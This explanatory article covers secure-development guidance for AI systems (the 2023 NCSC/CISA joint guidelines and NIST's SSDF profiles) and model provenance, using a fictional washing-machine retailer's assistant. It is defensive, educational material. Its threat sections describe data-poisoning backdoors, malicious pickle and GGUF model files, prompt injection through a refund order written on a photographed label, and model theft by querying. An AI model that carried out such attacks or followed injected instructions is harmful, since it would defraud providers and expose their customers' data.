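# Secure development guidance for AI systems and disclosure of model provenance

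## What an AI system is built from, and how its parts can be attacked

Secure development guidance for AI systems is advice on how to design, build, release, run and retire these systems so that attackers cannot easily corrupt, hijack or steal them. Much of it comes from national cyber security agencies, including the British and American agencies that led the joint guidelines of November 2023. Model provenance, a related subject, covers who made a model and which data and earlier models they made it from. The earlier models are called its lineage.

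Secure development and disclosure of model provenance are related because companies commonly build AI products from parts that other people made, and it is hard to secure a part without knowing its origin. Whether a company must also tell its customers about that origin is a separate question.

### A customer assistant and its parts

Pellmore, a fictional washing machine retailer, wants an assistant on its website to answer questions about repairs and refunds. Its engineers start with a language model, a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, store what it has learned and determine how it behaves. Anyone who has the file containing the weights can copy them.

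Pellmore downloads these weights from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, instead of training them itself. The model it uses is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and adapt its weights. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million models. It explains that developers reuse models because training one from scratch, starting from newly initialised weights, takes a great deal of money and computing power.

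The engineers then train the downloaded model further on several years of Pellmore's own support conversations. This further training is called fine-tuning, and the downloaded model is the base model for Pellmore's version. Customers like to send photographs of error codes, so the engineers add an image encoder, a model that turns a picture into numbers the language model can use. They get the encoder from a university laboratory. For translation, they rent a model from another company through an API (application programming interface), a connection over which one program sends requests to another. Pellmore sends text and gets text back, while the model's weights stay on the other company's servers.

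A year later the assistant costs too much to run, so Pellmore trains a smaller model on the large one's answers, a process called distillation. The small model may behave much like the large one without containing any of its weights. The maker of the base model may also have trained it on a stronger model's answers, and the downloaded files might not show this.

Pellmore has trained very little of this, yet it is the assistant's provider. *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, joint guidance led by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), defines a provider as a body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. More precisely, Pellmore is a downstream provider, since it builds on a model made by someone else.

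### What the company can know about them

The agencies treat the choice of whether to train, adapt or rent a model as a security decision. The choice also affects how much the company can learn about the model.

| How Pellmore gets a model | What it holds | What it can check | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains from scratch | Data, training code, weights | Its data sources and every step of training | Text that strangers wrote; outside software |
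| Fine-tunes an open-weight model | Base weights, its own data, new weights | Its own data; behaviour before and after | How the maker trained the base model, and on what |
| Uses a downloaded model unchanged | Weights | Behaviour; whether the file is the one the maker published | The model's whole history |
| Rents through an API | Only the answers | The answers it gets on the day | Which model is answering, and whether it will be the same one tomorrow |

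The check on a downloaded file uses a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from the file that changes if the file changes. The NCSC and its partners want makers to compute and share hashes as soon as they have trained a model. If the hash matches, Pellmore knows that nobody has altered the file since the maker published the value, but not how the maker produced the weights. That information usually comes from a model card, a short document in which the maker itself describes how it built the model and the model's uses and limits. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) points out that nothing in a model card enforces a check on the data, the training code or any model derived from them. It adds that different organisations often handle the data, training and deployment, so no single one can describe the whole chain from its own records.

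Another drawback of renting is that the operator can replace the model without Pellmore changing anything. The joint guidelines therefore advise offering previews of new models and numbered API versions.

The agencies say the makers of components should be responsible for the risk, because downstream providers, like ordinary users, typically lack the visibility or expertise to judge what they are using. If a maker cannot remove a risk, it should tell the next company in the supply chain what risk that company is accepting and how to use the component safely.

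Disclosing a model's lineage can both help and harm security. *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), from Britain's NCSC, warns that the risk of contamination rises when a company uses models without a transparent creation method. But it also warns that if attackers know which public model a company started from, they can develop an attack on their own copy, or on another model with the same parent, and the attack may well work on the company's version too. The NCSC advises weighing the benefit of releasing such information against the help it gives an attacker.

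### Four threats

Anyone who supplies training data can influence how a model behaves. Data poisoning means corrupting that data so that the model misbehaves, either generally or only when a particular trigger appears in the input. The triggered kind is called a backdoor, and ordinary testing can easily miss it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on 72 models trained from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models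 very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. However, gibberish is a mild harm, the largest models have far more than 13 billion parameters, and in a related experiment further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. Pellmore still has reason to worry, because it cannot see what went into its base model and its customers wrote half of its fine-tuning data.

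A model file can also carry ordinary malicious code. One common way to save a model is Python's pickle format, and a pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the model. Those instructions can call almost any function on the computer that opens the file, so loading a model can run an attacker's program. Safetensors, a safer format that Hugging Face released in 2022, holds only the values of the weights. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The drop is smaller than it looks, because Kellas's team counted all popular repositories and Qin's only new ones, but it does suggest that newer uploads favour safer formats. Scanning helps, but the scanner that Hugging Face uses wrongly flagged 177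 of 706 harmless models in Qin's tests. The joint guidelines advise treating imported weights as untrusted third-party code, scanning them and opening them in isolation.

An attacker can carry out prompt injection without access to the model's development. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it can mistake the material for instructions. For example, a customer could send Pellmore's assistant a photograph of a label on which someone has written an order to approve a refund. Pellmore could lose money if the assistant can issue refunds, while an assistant that can only talk would produce an embarrassing conversation. In its advice on the security of AI systems, the NCSC warned that this risk would grow as language models pass data to other applications, and that there were "no failsafe security measures" to remove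 it. The joint guidelines address the risk mostly outside the model, by limiting the actions it can trigger and using fail-safes that do not rely on AI. Pellmore might let the assistant propose a refund but require a member of staff to approve it.

An attacker can steal a model by breaking in and copying its weights, or by querying its public interface until the answers are enough to rebuild its functions or recover some of its training data. Preventing the first requires ordinary computer security, while preventing the second requires controls that monitor the interface for suspicious patterns of queries. Rebuilding a model from its answers is much the same procedure as the distillation Pellmore carried out on its own assistant. Pellmore's main risk is the theft of its fine-tuned model and the customer conversations used to train it, since anyone can already download the base model.

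### What governments had published by mid-2023

The NCSC's machine learning principles of August 2022 dealt with these problems most directly. They examined how an attacker could target each stage of a generic machine learning project, from the first requirements to the disposal of the model. Each principle came with a reason, goals and some possible ways to meet them, but the principles were not meant as a checklist. The document acknowledged that many defences in the academic literature were imperfect or had never been used outside the laboratory, and it recommended techniques for finding poisoned data only as a last resort.

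The American contribution was about software in general. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, published its framework in February 2022. Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson (2022), in *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1*, sort their practices into four groups:

- prepare the organisation, including its staff and tools;
- protect the software from tampering and unauthorised access;
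- produce software with few vulnerabilities;
- respond to the vulnerabilities that remain.

The SSDF describes outcomes and leaves the methods open. For example, it says a producer should know which security requirements its suppliers have to meet, and suggests demanding provenance data for every component as one way to do this. Provenance here covers a component's origin, development, ownership and location, and the changes made to it, so the term applies to model weights as well as code libraries. NIST released a draft successor, *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), for public comment in December 2025.

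A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. President Biden's May 2021 executive order on cybersecurity (Federal Register, 2021) compares it to the list of ingredients on food packaging. When someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component, a company with an SBOM can look up whether its products contain that component. The US Department of Commerce published the first official specification, *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021), two months after the order. It lists seven pieces of information for each component: supplier, name, version, any other identifiers, what it forms part of, who wrote the entry and when.

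For Pellmore, such a list would cover the software that loads and runs the assistant but contain little information about the model. Safronov and colleagues argue that ordinary SBOMs are poorly suited to AI systems, which also depend on training data, training code, configuration and weights that are only loosely tied to one another and keep changing. Later work on an SBOM for AI tries to add the missing entries.

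Secure by design completes the picture. The phrase was not new, but in April 2023 it acquired an official meaning in CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued with nine other agencies from the United States and six allied countries. The agencies complained that technology makers habitually fixed flaws after the sale and left customers to install the repairs at their own expense. A product is secure by design, on their account, if its maker has built it to give reasonable protection against attackers and treated customers' security as a core business goal from before development began. It is secure by default if it comes with its safest settings already switched on, at no extra charge, as cars come with seatbelts. The agencies set out three principles:

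1. "The burden of security should not fall solely on the customer."
2. "Embrace radical transparency and accountability."
3. "Build organizational structure and leadership to achieve these goals."

In the joint guidelines, seven months later, the first principle became "taking ownership of security outcomes for customers", the second was unchanged, and the third gained the aim of making secure by design "a top business priority". In April 2023, the agencies had illustrated "radical transparency" with complete public records of vulnerabilities and figures on how many customers use strong authentication. These are more modest disclosures than the name of Pellmore's base model, which the phrase might seem to require. The agencies recommended SBOMs separately, as one practice among many. They also conceded that the approach might raise development costs and that products built this way would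 still have vulnerabilities.

### Guidance, standards, purchasing conditions and law

None of these texts required Pellmore to do anything. The NCSC's principles and the secure-by-design paper are guidance, which a company may follow or ignore without penalty. Technical standards are also voluntary by themselves, but they specify requirements or formats precisely enough for outsiders to check a product against them, as SPDX and CycloneDX do for the layout of an SBOM. The SSDF comes from a standards agency but is closer to guidance, because Souppaya and colleagues expect each producer to decide how far and how formally to apply it. The Department of Commerce said that its minimum elements created no new federal requirements.

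A law binds a company regardless of who its customers are, and a regulator or court can punish the company for breaking it. The secure-by-design paper cited one example, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which was then still a proposal.

A procurement condition, a term that a buyer sets for anyone who wants its business, falls between guidance and law. The 2021 executive order instructed federal agencies, and it affected software companies through what those agencies could buy. According to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026), agencies later had to obtain a signed form in which producers vouched for their own practices before using certain software. Such a condition can have real force but be withdrawn overnight. On 23 January 2026, the White House budget director withdrew the requirement as "unproven and burdensome"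 in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). Each agency now decides for itself whether to use the form or to require by contract that the producer supply an SBOM on request.

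## The joint guidelines of November 2023 and their four stages

The joint guidelines are also voluntary. CISA (2023) announced them on 26 November 2023, and the NCSC published them in Britain the next day. The 20-page document groups 17 items into four stages of a system's life: secure design, secure development, secure deployment, and secure operation and maintenance.

Most items describe a provider that already follows the recommended practice. The agencies address the reader as "you" and use the present tense, as in "You know where your assets reside". A company can check whether each sentence is true of it, but the document contains hardly any numbers or tests to help it decide.

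### Who the guidelines cover

The NCSC and its partners wrote the guidelines for providers of any system that uses AI, whether "created from scratch or built on top of tools and services" that others supply. They use "AI" to mean machine learning of every kind, in which a program learns patterns from data, and exclude systems that follow hand-written rules. The AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at the start of the same month had focused mainly on frontier models, the most advanced ones, but CISA noted in its announcement that the guidelines apply to all AI systems. They therefore cover Pellmore's assistant, even though it is not frontier AI.

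The agencies wrote mainly for a narrower audience of providers who use a model hosted by an organisation or reached through an external API. Pellmore does both, running its own fine-tuned assistant and renting its translation. For more detail, the agencies refer readers to the NCSC's *Machine learning principles*. The two documents differ in scope, because the principles do not specifically cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

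### Who answers for security

The agencies observe that it is less and less common for a single provider to prepare the data, build the model and run the system for a user who types in questions and reads the answers. Providers now build in other people's software, data, models and remote services, so end users cannot easily tell who is responsible for what.

The agencies address this by treating any company that builds in someone else's component as a user of that component. The university laboratory that developed Pellmore's image encoder is a provider and Pellmore is its user, and Pellmore is the provider to its own customers. The laboratory is therefore responsible for the encoder's security, and it should warn of the risks it cannot remove, including those that Pellmore's customers will bear.

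Suppose the laboratory knows that changes too faint for a person to notice can make the encoder misread a photograph. The laboratory may be unable to fix this, but if it warns Pellmore, Pellmore can decide never to approve a refund based on a photograph alone.

Paul Brucciani, an adviser at the security firm WithSecure, highlighted this allocation to Silicon Republic, noting that a provider is responsible for its own data, design and maintenance and also for the security of users further down the supply chain. The allocation works best when the two companies have a contract. The maker of Pellmore's base model released the weights for anyone to download, so it does not know that Pellmore exists and cannot notify it directly. The maker can put warnings in the model card. If that is not enough, the agencies advise Pellmore only to follow its existing risk management policies, as it would with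 any supplier that falls short.

The agencies want providers to treat AI security risks as critical when a compromise could do widespread physical or reputational damage, stop much of the business, leak confidential information or have legal consequences. The possible leak alone could make the risks critical for an assistant that holds years of customers' complaints and home addresses.

### Secure design

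Two of the four design items concern awareness of threats. Senior leaders should understand the threats to AI systems and the defences against them, and data scientists and developers should keep up with new ones. The provider trains its developers in secure coding and gives users guidance on the risks specific to AI. It then models the threats to its own system by working out what would happen to the system, its users, the organisation and wider society if an attacker took over a component or the component behaved unexpectedly, and it records the resulting decisions. The kind of data affects how attractive a system is to attackers, so Pellmore's support conversations make its assistant a more tempting target than a chatbot built only on washing machine manuals.

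The longest item in the document concerns the design itself. The provider should be confident that AI is the right tool for the task at all. If it is, the provider chooses between training, reusing and renting a model. The agencies do not rank these options. They ask for a choice that suits the provider's requirements, and they attach checks to the use of anything from outside:

- Before working with an external model provider, the company examines that provider's own security.
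- Before using an external software library, it checks, for example, whether the library can load an untrusted model without at once exposing the computer to whatever code is inside.
- It scans imported models and weights and opens them in a sandbox, a closed environment from which a program cannot reach the rest of the computer.
- Before sending data to an external API, it controls what may leave, for example by making users log in and confirm before they send anything sensitive.

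Other parts of the item apply to both in-house and external models. The provider checks and cleans the data that goes into the model, including user feedback. It gives users useful answers without details that would help an attacker. It limits each user to the functions they need, explains riskier capabilities, and requires users to opt in to them.

The last design item lists considerations for choosing a particular model. The number of parameters and the architecture affect how much training data a model needs and how well it copes when its inputs change. A simpler model may be easier to interpret and debug than a large one, which could matter to a retailer that wants to know why its assistant refused a refund. The provider also considers:

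- how easily it can adapt the model;
- the quality, age and sensitivity of the training data;
- whether to harden the model against attack;
- the provenance of the model, its data and the tools that go with it.

It should revisit the choice as research on attacks advances.

### Secure development

Once development starts, the provider holds its AI suppliers to the standards it already applies to other software suppliers, and it keeps checking them for as long as the system runs. It gets models, data, libraries and hardware from verified developers who secure and document them well. It also keeps an alternative ready for critical functions. Pellmore, for example, could have a second translation service that it can switch to in an afternoon.

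The word "verified" does not specify what has been checked. Hugging Face gives badges to organisations whose identity it has confirmed, but Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, point out that the badges are not security audits. The agencies recommend a framework called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) for tracking suppliers' attestations, which are statements vouching for how they built something.

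The agencies say the provider should also know what assets it has and where it keeps them. These assets are the models, data, user feedback, prompts, software, documentation, logs and assessments, including any findings about unsafe capabilities. The provider should track versions, control access, treat logs as sensitive data and be able to restore a known good copy after an attack. It should also limit the data the AI system can reach and handle the system's output according to how sensitive the input was. For example, a summary of a customer's complaint needs the same care as the complaint.

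Next comes documentation. The provider records how it created each model, dataset and system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before any user types a word) and how it will manage them over their lives. The security-relevant details include:

- the sources of training data, including data for fine-tuning and feedback from people;
- the intended scope, limitations and guardrails;
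- hashes or signatures;
- how long to retain things and how often to review them;
- the ways in which the model might fail.

The guidelines suggest model cards, data cards and software bills of materials (SBOMs) as formats. A provider that recorded all this would have most of a model's history on file. The list does not explicitly include the base model's name, but a full account of how the provider created the model would almost have to include it.

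The fourth development item is technical debt, meaning engineering shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. The agencies expect AI developers to have a lot of it, because development moves fast and there are few established protocols. They do not consider the debt bad in itself, but they want developers to manage it from the start. This item also contains the guidelines' only reference to retiring a system, a parenthesis about decommissioning plans. The NCSC's 2022 principles had treated disposal as a separate stage.

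### Secure deployment

Much of the deployment stage applies ordinary security measures to AI systems. The provider controls access to its APIs, models, data and training pipelines, in both research and the live product, and keeps sensitive code and data in separate environments. It also guards against attackers who try to steal its model by breaking in or reconstruct it by querying it.

The hashes a provider shares should cover its weights, datasets and checkpoints, which are copies that developers save partway through training. The provider can add signatures or use them instead. A signature proves more than a hash because only the holder of a secret key can make it, so the agencies also remind providers to manage their keys well. Pellmore's customers would have no use for either, since they never receive the model file, but its staff could use them to confirm that the model running today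 is the one they trained. For very sensitive data, the agencies mention stronger techniques, such as homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data while it stays encrypted. They warn that such theoretical guarantees can be difficult or expensive to apply.

The agencies regard security incidents as inevitable, so they advise providers to plan for several scenarios, keep offline backups of critical resources and train the people who will respond. They also advise providers to give customers good audit logs at no extra charge, so that customers can investigate incidents on their side.

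Under the guidelines, providers put a model or system through "appropriate and effective" security evaluation before release, such as benchmarking and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Providers also tell users about known limitations. Tests for safety or fairness are outside the scope of the guidelines. The agencies set no pass mark and do not say who should do the testing, so a provider could claim to have followed the advice after either a month of attacks by outside specialists or an afternoon of testing with a free tool.

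The final deployment item is to make safe use easy. Ideally, the most secure setting is the only one. If users need a choice, the default should be broadly secure against common threats. The provider should state clearly which parts of security are the user's responsibility, and whether it will use people's data for retraining or let employees read it.

### Secure operation and maintenance

After release, the provider measures the system's outputs to detect sudden or gradual changes in behaviour. These changes can come from an intruder or from natural drift, as when Pellmore starts selling a new range of machines and customers ask about error codes the assistant has never seen. The provider also logs inputs, within the limits of privacy law, so that it can investigate misuse. It may also look for inputs designed to fool the system. Some of these exploit preparation steps such as resizing.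 For example, a picture can look harmless at full size but show something else after the software shrinks it.

Updates are harder to get right for AI than for other software. The agencies want automatic updates by default in every product, which is standard advice. They also acknowledge that changing a model, its data or its prompts can change how the system behaves, so they want providers to treat a major update like a new version and help users evaluate it beforehand. These aims can conflict. Pellmore might want a security fix installed overnight but also want a week to test new behaviour that comes with it, and the agencies do not say which should take priority.

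Finally, the provider shares what it learns through information-sharing groups, gives security researchers permission to look for and report flaws, and publishes bulletins about vulnerabilities when the wider community needs to know.

### Evidence on imported weights

In 2023 the agencies offered little evidence for treating imported weights as untrusted code. In their passage on software libraries, they cite a GitHub demonstration in which a malicious layer in a model built with TensorFlow, a common machine learning framework, let an attacker run code. Researchers have since counted malicious files on public repositories, but their results differ widely, mostly because they counted different things.

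Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) gives the largest figure. By 1 April 2025, the security company, a Hugging Face partner, had scanned 4.47 million model versions and identified 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues across 51,700 models. A suspicious feature is not necessarily an attack, so the figure is a poor measure of how much malware there is.

Confirmed malware is much rarer. The first systematic study of malicious code on model hubs, *Models Are Codes* (2024), appeared the year after the guidelines. It found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or about one in 7,700, according to *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026).

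Ali and Case then ran their own search of 145,000 models uploaded to three platforms between 25 March and 5 May 2026. Most scanners check a file for commands on a list of dangerous ones, so an attacker can evade them by using an equivalent command that is not listed. Ali and Case instead loaded and ran each model and recorded its requests to the operating system, such as requests to open a network connection or start another program. They separated the model's own requests from those of the surrounding software and compared the sequences with 195 attack patterns.

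Ali and Case found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600. They describe two as real-world malware. One opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker type commands on the victim's computer. It went undetected for three days and was downloaded 108 times. The other collected information about the computer and sent it out. The rate is higher than in 2024, but this does not show that the problem has grown, because the methods differ and Ali and Case looked only at six weeks of new uploads, which Hugging Face had had little time to clean up.

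At the low end, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total, though a download does not prove that a computer was infected. The cases are interesting because GGUF, a common format for models run on personal computers, is one of the safer formats that hold data instead of instructions. In the main campaign, the attacker added a Windows trojan to the end of the file and later altered the chat template, which formats every prompt, so that the model would print the command for unpacking the trojan.

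Some repositories also contain ordinary code. Siddiq and colleagues studied five model-sharing platforms and found around 45,000 repositories with custom code that can run when someone loads the model. Hugging Face had 36,697 of them, or 1.74% of the total. Developers often have a good reason to include such code, since a new architecture may need code to describe it. The user has to turn on a setting called "trust_remote_code", which lets the repository's code do anything the user's other programs can do. Many developers wrongly believed that the setting only allowed the software to read metadata. Storing the weights in a safe format does not protect against this code. However, Siddiq's team did not find widespread attacks. Most of the warnings from one of their main tools were about low-severity programming faults, and the matches with malware signatures mostly reflected file formats and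 checks for virtual machines.

Pellmore cannot leave the scanning to the platform. Siddiq and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, only Hugging Face had documented automatic security scans of uploads. OpenMMLab relied on maintainers to review contributions, the other three platforms had documented no scanning, and none ran custom code in a full sandbox. Scanners also miss threats and raise false alarms. Four existing tools detected 29%, 56%, 80% and 93% of Ali and Case's 41 models, and Hugging Face uses PickleScan, the one that detected 56%. In the popular recent repositories that Qin and colleagues examined, Hugging Face had labelled 21 files as unsafe, all of them apparently harmless.

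The evidence therefore supports the agencies' advice, though it supports isolation more strongly than scanning. A sandbox limits the damage from a malicious file that the scanner missed. The risk from any single download is small, especially if the model is popular and comes from a known maker, but the precaution takes little time, since Ali and Case's method took a median of 12.3 seconds per model. Neither measure would protect Pellmore from a backdoor in the weights, which can be present in a file that contains no malicious code.

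### What the guidelines ask about a model's origin

The guidelines are meant for providers of systems created from scratch and of systems built on other people's tools. The agencies mention both so that neither group can claim an exemption, and providers do not have to say which group they belong to. The agencies do not define "from scratch", but they apply it to whole systems, so Pellmore would still be building on others' tools if it trained its own language model but borrowed the image encoder.

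Origin comes up in other places, as a matter for the provider's own judgement and records.

| Part of the guidelines | What the provider does | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model | Considers the provenance of the model, its training data and its tools | The provider itself |
| Securing the supply chain | Uses verified developers and tracks their attestations | The provider, from its suppliers |
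| Documentation | Records how it made the model and the sources of its training data | Not specified |
| Hashes and signatures | Shares them so that others can validate the files | Whoever uses the files |
| Risks it cannot remove | Explains them and advises on secure use | Users further down the chain |

Pellmore could do everything in the table without telling customers which base model it used. The agencies say comprehensive documentation supports transparency and accountability, but they do not ask anyone to publish it. They come closest to requiring disclosure where a component has a risk its maker cannot remove. If the laboratory had built its encoder on a model with a known backdoor, it would struggle to explain the danger properly without naming that model. But it would have to know about the backdoor first, and it would still decide how much to reveal.

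### How the agencies wrote the document

The NCSC's launch press release, *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, describes the guidelines as British-led and developed with CISA, industry experts and 21 other agencies and ministries. Counting the NCSC, 23 bodies from 18 countries took part. Three were from the United States (CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI), and Estonia, Japan and Poland supplied two each. The participating countries included all of the G7, Chile, Nigeria, Singapore and South Korea, but not China. No European Union institution took part.

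The acknowledgements list 17 organisations that contributed. Eleven are companies: Anthropic, Databricks, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Imbue, Inflection, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir and Scale AI. The other six are research bodies, including the Alan Turing Institute, RAND and two Stanford programmes. The companies mostly sell models, data or AI platforms, while the guidelines are aimed mainly at businesses that buy them. The drafters deserve credit for nonetheless placing responsibility on the makers of components.

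Press reports sometimes gave the companies a larger role than this. Computer Weekly's *NCSC publishes landmark guidelines on AI cyber security* lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the organisations that had endorsed and co-sealed the document. The document itself lists only government bodies as publishers and the companies as contributors. Amazon is not among the 17 contributors. It may have been on an earlier list, because the law firm Gowling WLG, in Mondaq's *New international cyber guidelines for providers of AI systems*, counted 19 contributing organisations at the launch and named Amazon as one.

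Neither the press release nor the NCSC's launch blog mentions a public consultation. The NCSC official Claire W wrote in *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI* that the NCSC and CISA would regularly review the guidelines and welcomed feedback on how organisations had implemented them. This invited companies and researchers outside the drafting group to comment on the finished text, whereas NIST put its draft of SSDF Version 1.2 out for public comment.

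### Reception and later changes

Officials presented the guidelines as a diplomatic success. Alejandro Mayorkas, then US Secretary of Homeland Security, called them a "historic agreement" that developers must invest in protecting customers at each step. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that a senior American official described them as the first detailed international agreement on keeping AI safe from rogue actors. It added that they were non-binding and that most of their recommendations were general, such as vetting software suppliers. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *United States, UK, and others Unveil International Agreement* (2023), listed items that were no more specific: staying aware of threats, having procedures for incidents and assessing whether design choices are appropriate.

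SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) was harsher, calling the document a "curious collection of common sense suggestions" that repeated long-held security precepts. The criticism is partly fair, since backups, access controls and staff training belong in guidance for any software, and the agencies wanted providers to read the document alongside established practice. But the advice on weights, prompts, training data and the side effects of model updates goes beyond the general software guidance NIST had published the year before.

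A more serious weakness is that the agencies created no reporting form, audit or threshold, so nobody can say how many providers follow the guidelines or whether those that do suffer fewer attacks.

Defenders replied that agreement across so many countries was valuable in itself. Lindy Cameron, then head of the NCSC, spoke of a "truly global, common understanding" of the risks and how to reduce them, and CISA's director, Jen Easterly, praised the unity behind secure by design. Brucciani told Computer Weekly that guidelines are quick to produce because they need no legislation, but that the agencies had still gathered their signatories impressively fast. He thought speed mattered because AI was like molten glass, easy to shape only until it cools. He also remarked on the EU's absence. Toby Lewis of the security company Darktrace, who had worked at the NCSC, welcomed the guidelines as a blueprint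 but wanted developers to also show users how their AI reaches its answers.

Lawyers saw ways the guidelines could have legal effects despite being voluntary. Gowling WLG advised that providers would be liable for breaching them only if they had promised customers in a contract to comply. If Pellmore licensed its assistant to other retailers and made such a promise, those retailers could hold it to every item. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* (2023) notes that numerous state and federal laws in the United States require "reasonable" or "appropriate" security. What those terms meant for AI was largely unsettled, and the firm suggested that regulators might use the guidelines as a baseline.

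The promised reviews have produced no public revision. In April 2026 the copy on the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) website still gave 27 November 2023 as the date of both first publication and last update. The acknowledgements have changed in the Chinese translation, NCSC and CISA's *安全AI系统开发指南* (2024), which lists 16 contributors and omits Inflection. Governments have put their newer advice into separate documents. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, written for a later British code, lists the joint guidelines as a reference.

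## US guidance on securing models and training data, 2024 to 2026

The main US document on developing AI models securely is NIST's adaptation of its Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF). *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) keeps the framework's general practices and adds advice on weights, training data and other parts that ordinary software lacks. NIST numbers the document SP 800-218A and calls it a community profile, meaning a version of the framework enhanced for one kind of use. Developers need the SSDF as well, because it contains most of the examples of how to carry out a task.

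Generative AI produces new content, such as text or images, so Pellmore's language model counts as generative AI whatever its size. A dual-use foundation model is a general-purpose model that has at least tens of billions of parameters and could perform well at dangerous tasks, such as helping a novice design a biological weapon.

NIST's profile covers sourcing data, designing, training, fine-tuning and evaluating models, and building them into other software. It does not cover running finished systems or risks other than cybersecurity.

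### Audiences, priorities and kinds of advice

NIST wrote for AI model producers, who develop their own models; AI system producers, who develop software that uses a model; and AI system acquirers, who obtain a product or service that contains AI. Pellmore is a system producer because its assistant runs on a language model, and an acquirer because it rents its translation service. It is arguably a model producer too, since NIST treats fine-tuning as part of model development.

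When several organisations are involved, NIST expects them to share the work. An acquirer can sign an agreement with its suppliers on who is responsible for each task and how each party will attest that it has done its part. NIST leaves this division to negotiation, whereas the joint guidelines of 2023 place more of the responsibility on the makers of components.

The profile keeps the SSDF's four groups of practices. It contains 48 tasks, six of them new.

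| Practice group | Tasks | High priority | New tasks | An example of the AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the organisation | 14 | 8 | 1 | Monitor the computers that hold models, weights and training data |
| Protect the software | 6 | 3 | 2 | Provide hashes or signatures for a model and its documentation |
| Produce well-secured software | 19 | 8 | 3 | Test a model again after retraining it or adding a data source |
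| Respond to vulnerabilities | 9 | 2 | 0 | Decide in advance when to stop using a model or go back to an earlier version |

NIST rated 21 tasks as high priority, 22 as medium and five as low. High-priority tasks are critically important to the security of model development compared with the other tasks. Medium-priority tasks directly support that security, and low-priority tasks are useful but generally no more important than most. NIST expects organisations to use these ratings only as a starting point for their own.

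NIST lists AI-specific advice under most tasks and labels each item R, C or N. A recommendation (R) is something the organisation should do, a consideration (C) is something it should consider doing, and a note (N) only gives information. For example, NIST recommends allowing only indirect access to weights, so that people and programs can use a model without reading its weights file. It lists preventing all human access to the weights as a consideration.

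Even the profile's recommendations are optional. Booth and colleagues say that the profile is not a checklist, and they expect organisations to adapt or omit items after weighing risk, cost and feasibility. They explain what to do more than how to do it, and NIST was considering adding one-sentence implementation examples to a future version.

### Protecting the weights

One of the new high-priority tasks, PS.1.3, is to "Protect all model weights and configuration parameter data from unauthorized access and modification." NIST makes four recommendations for it:

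- keep the weights and configuration parameters separate from the data used to train, test, fine-tune and align the model (aligning means training it to behave as its makers intend);
- monitor the integrity of the weights continuously and, for closed models only, their confidentiality;
- give people and programs no more access than they need during development;
- add further protection in proportion to the risk, such as encryption, hashes, digital signatures, approval by more than one person, or machines with no connection to a network.

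Pellmore's base model is already public, so the company needs to protect only its integrity. An intruder who changed the company's copy could add a backdoor. The fine-tuned model needs protection for both its integrity and its confidentiality.

NIST does not specify which protections are justified at each level of risk. A machine disconnected from networks might suit a leading laboratory's archive copy of an unreleased model, but it would not work for the copy that serves Pellmore's customers.

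### Checking the training data

NIST wrote a new practice for training data, with three tasks. In the first, PW.3.1, which has high priority, NIST asks developers to "Analyze data for signs of data poisoning, bias, homogeneity, and tampering" before using it, and to reduce the risks as necessary. NIST recommends verifying the data's integrity, and its provenance when known. It suggests methods such as anomaly detection, filtering and fact-checking, and asks developers to consider having a person examine the data. The mention of bias is a little odd, since NIST elsewhere in the profile describes bias as a separate kind of risk that organisations should manage by other means.

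The second task, which has medium priority, is to track the provenance of all data where it is known and to document which data have no known provenance. NIST accepts that developers cannot always find out where data came from, but thinks a record of the gaps is still useful. The third task, also of medium priority, is to include adversarial samples (inputs designed to fool a model) in the training and testing data so that the model resists attacks better.

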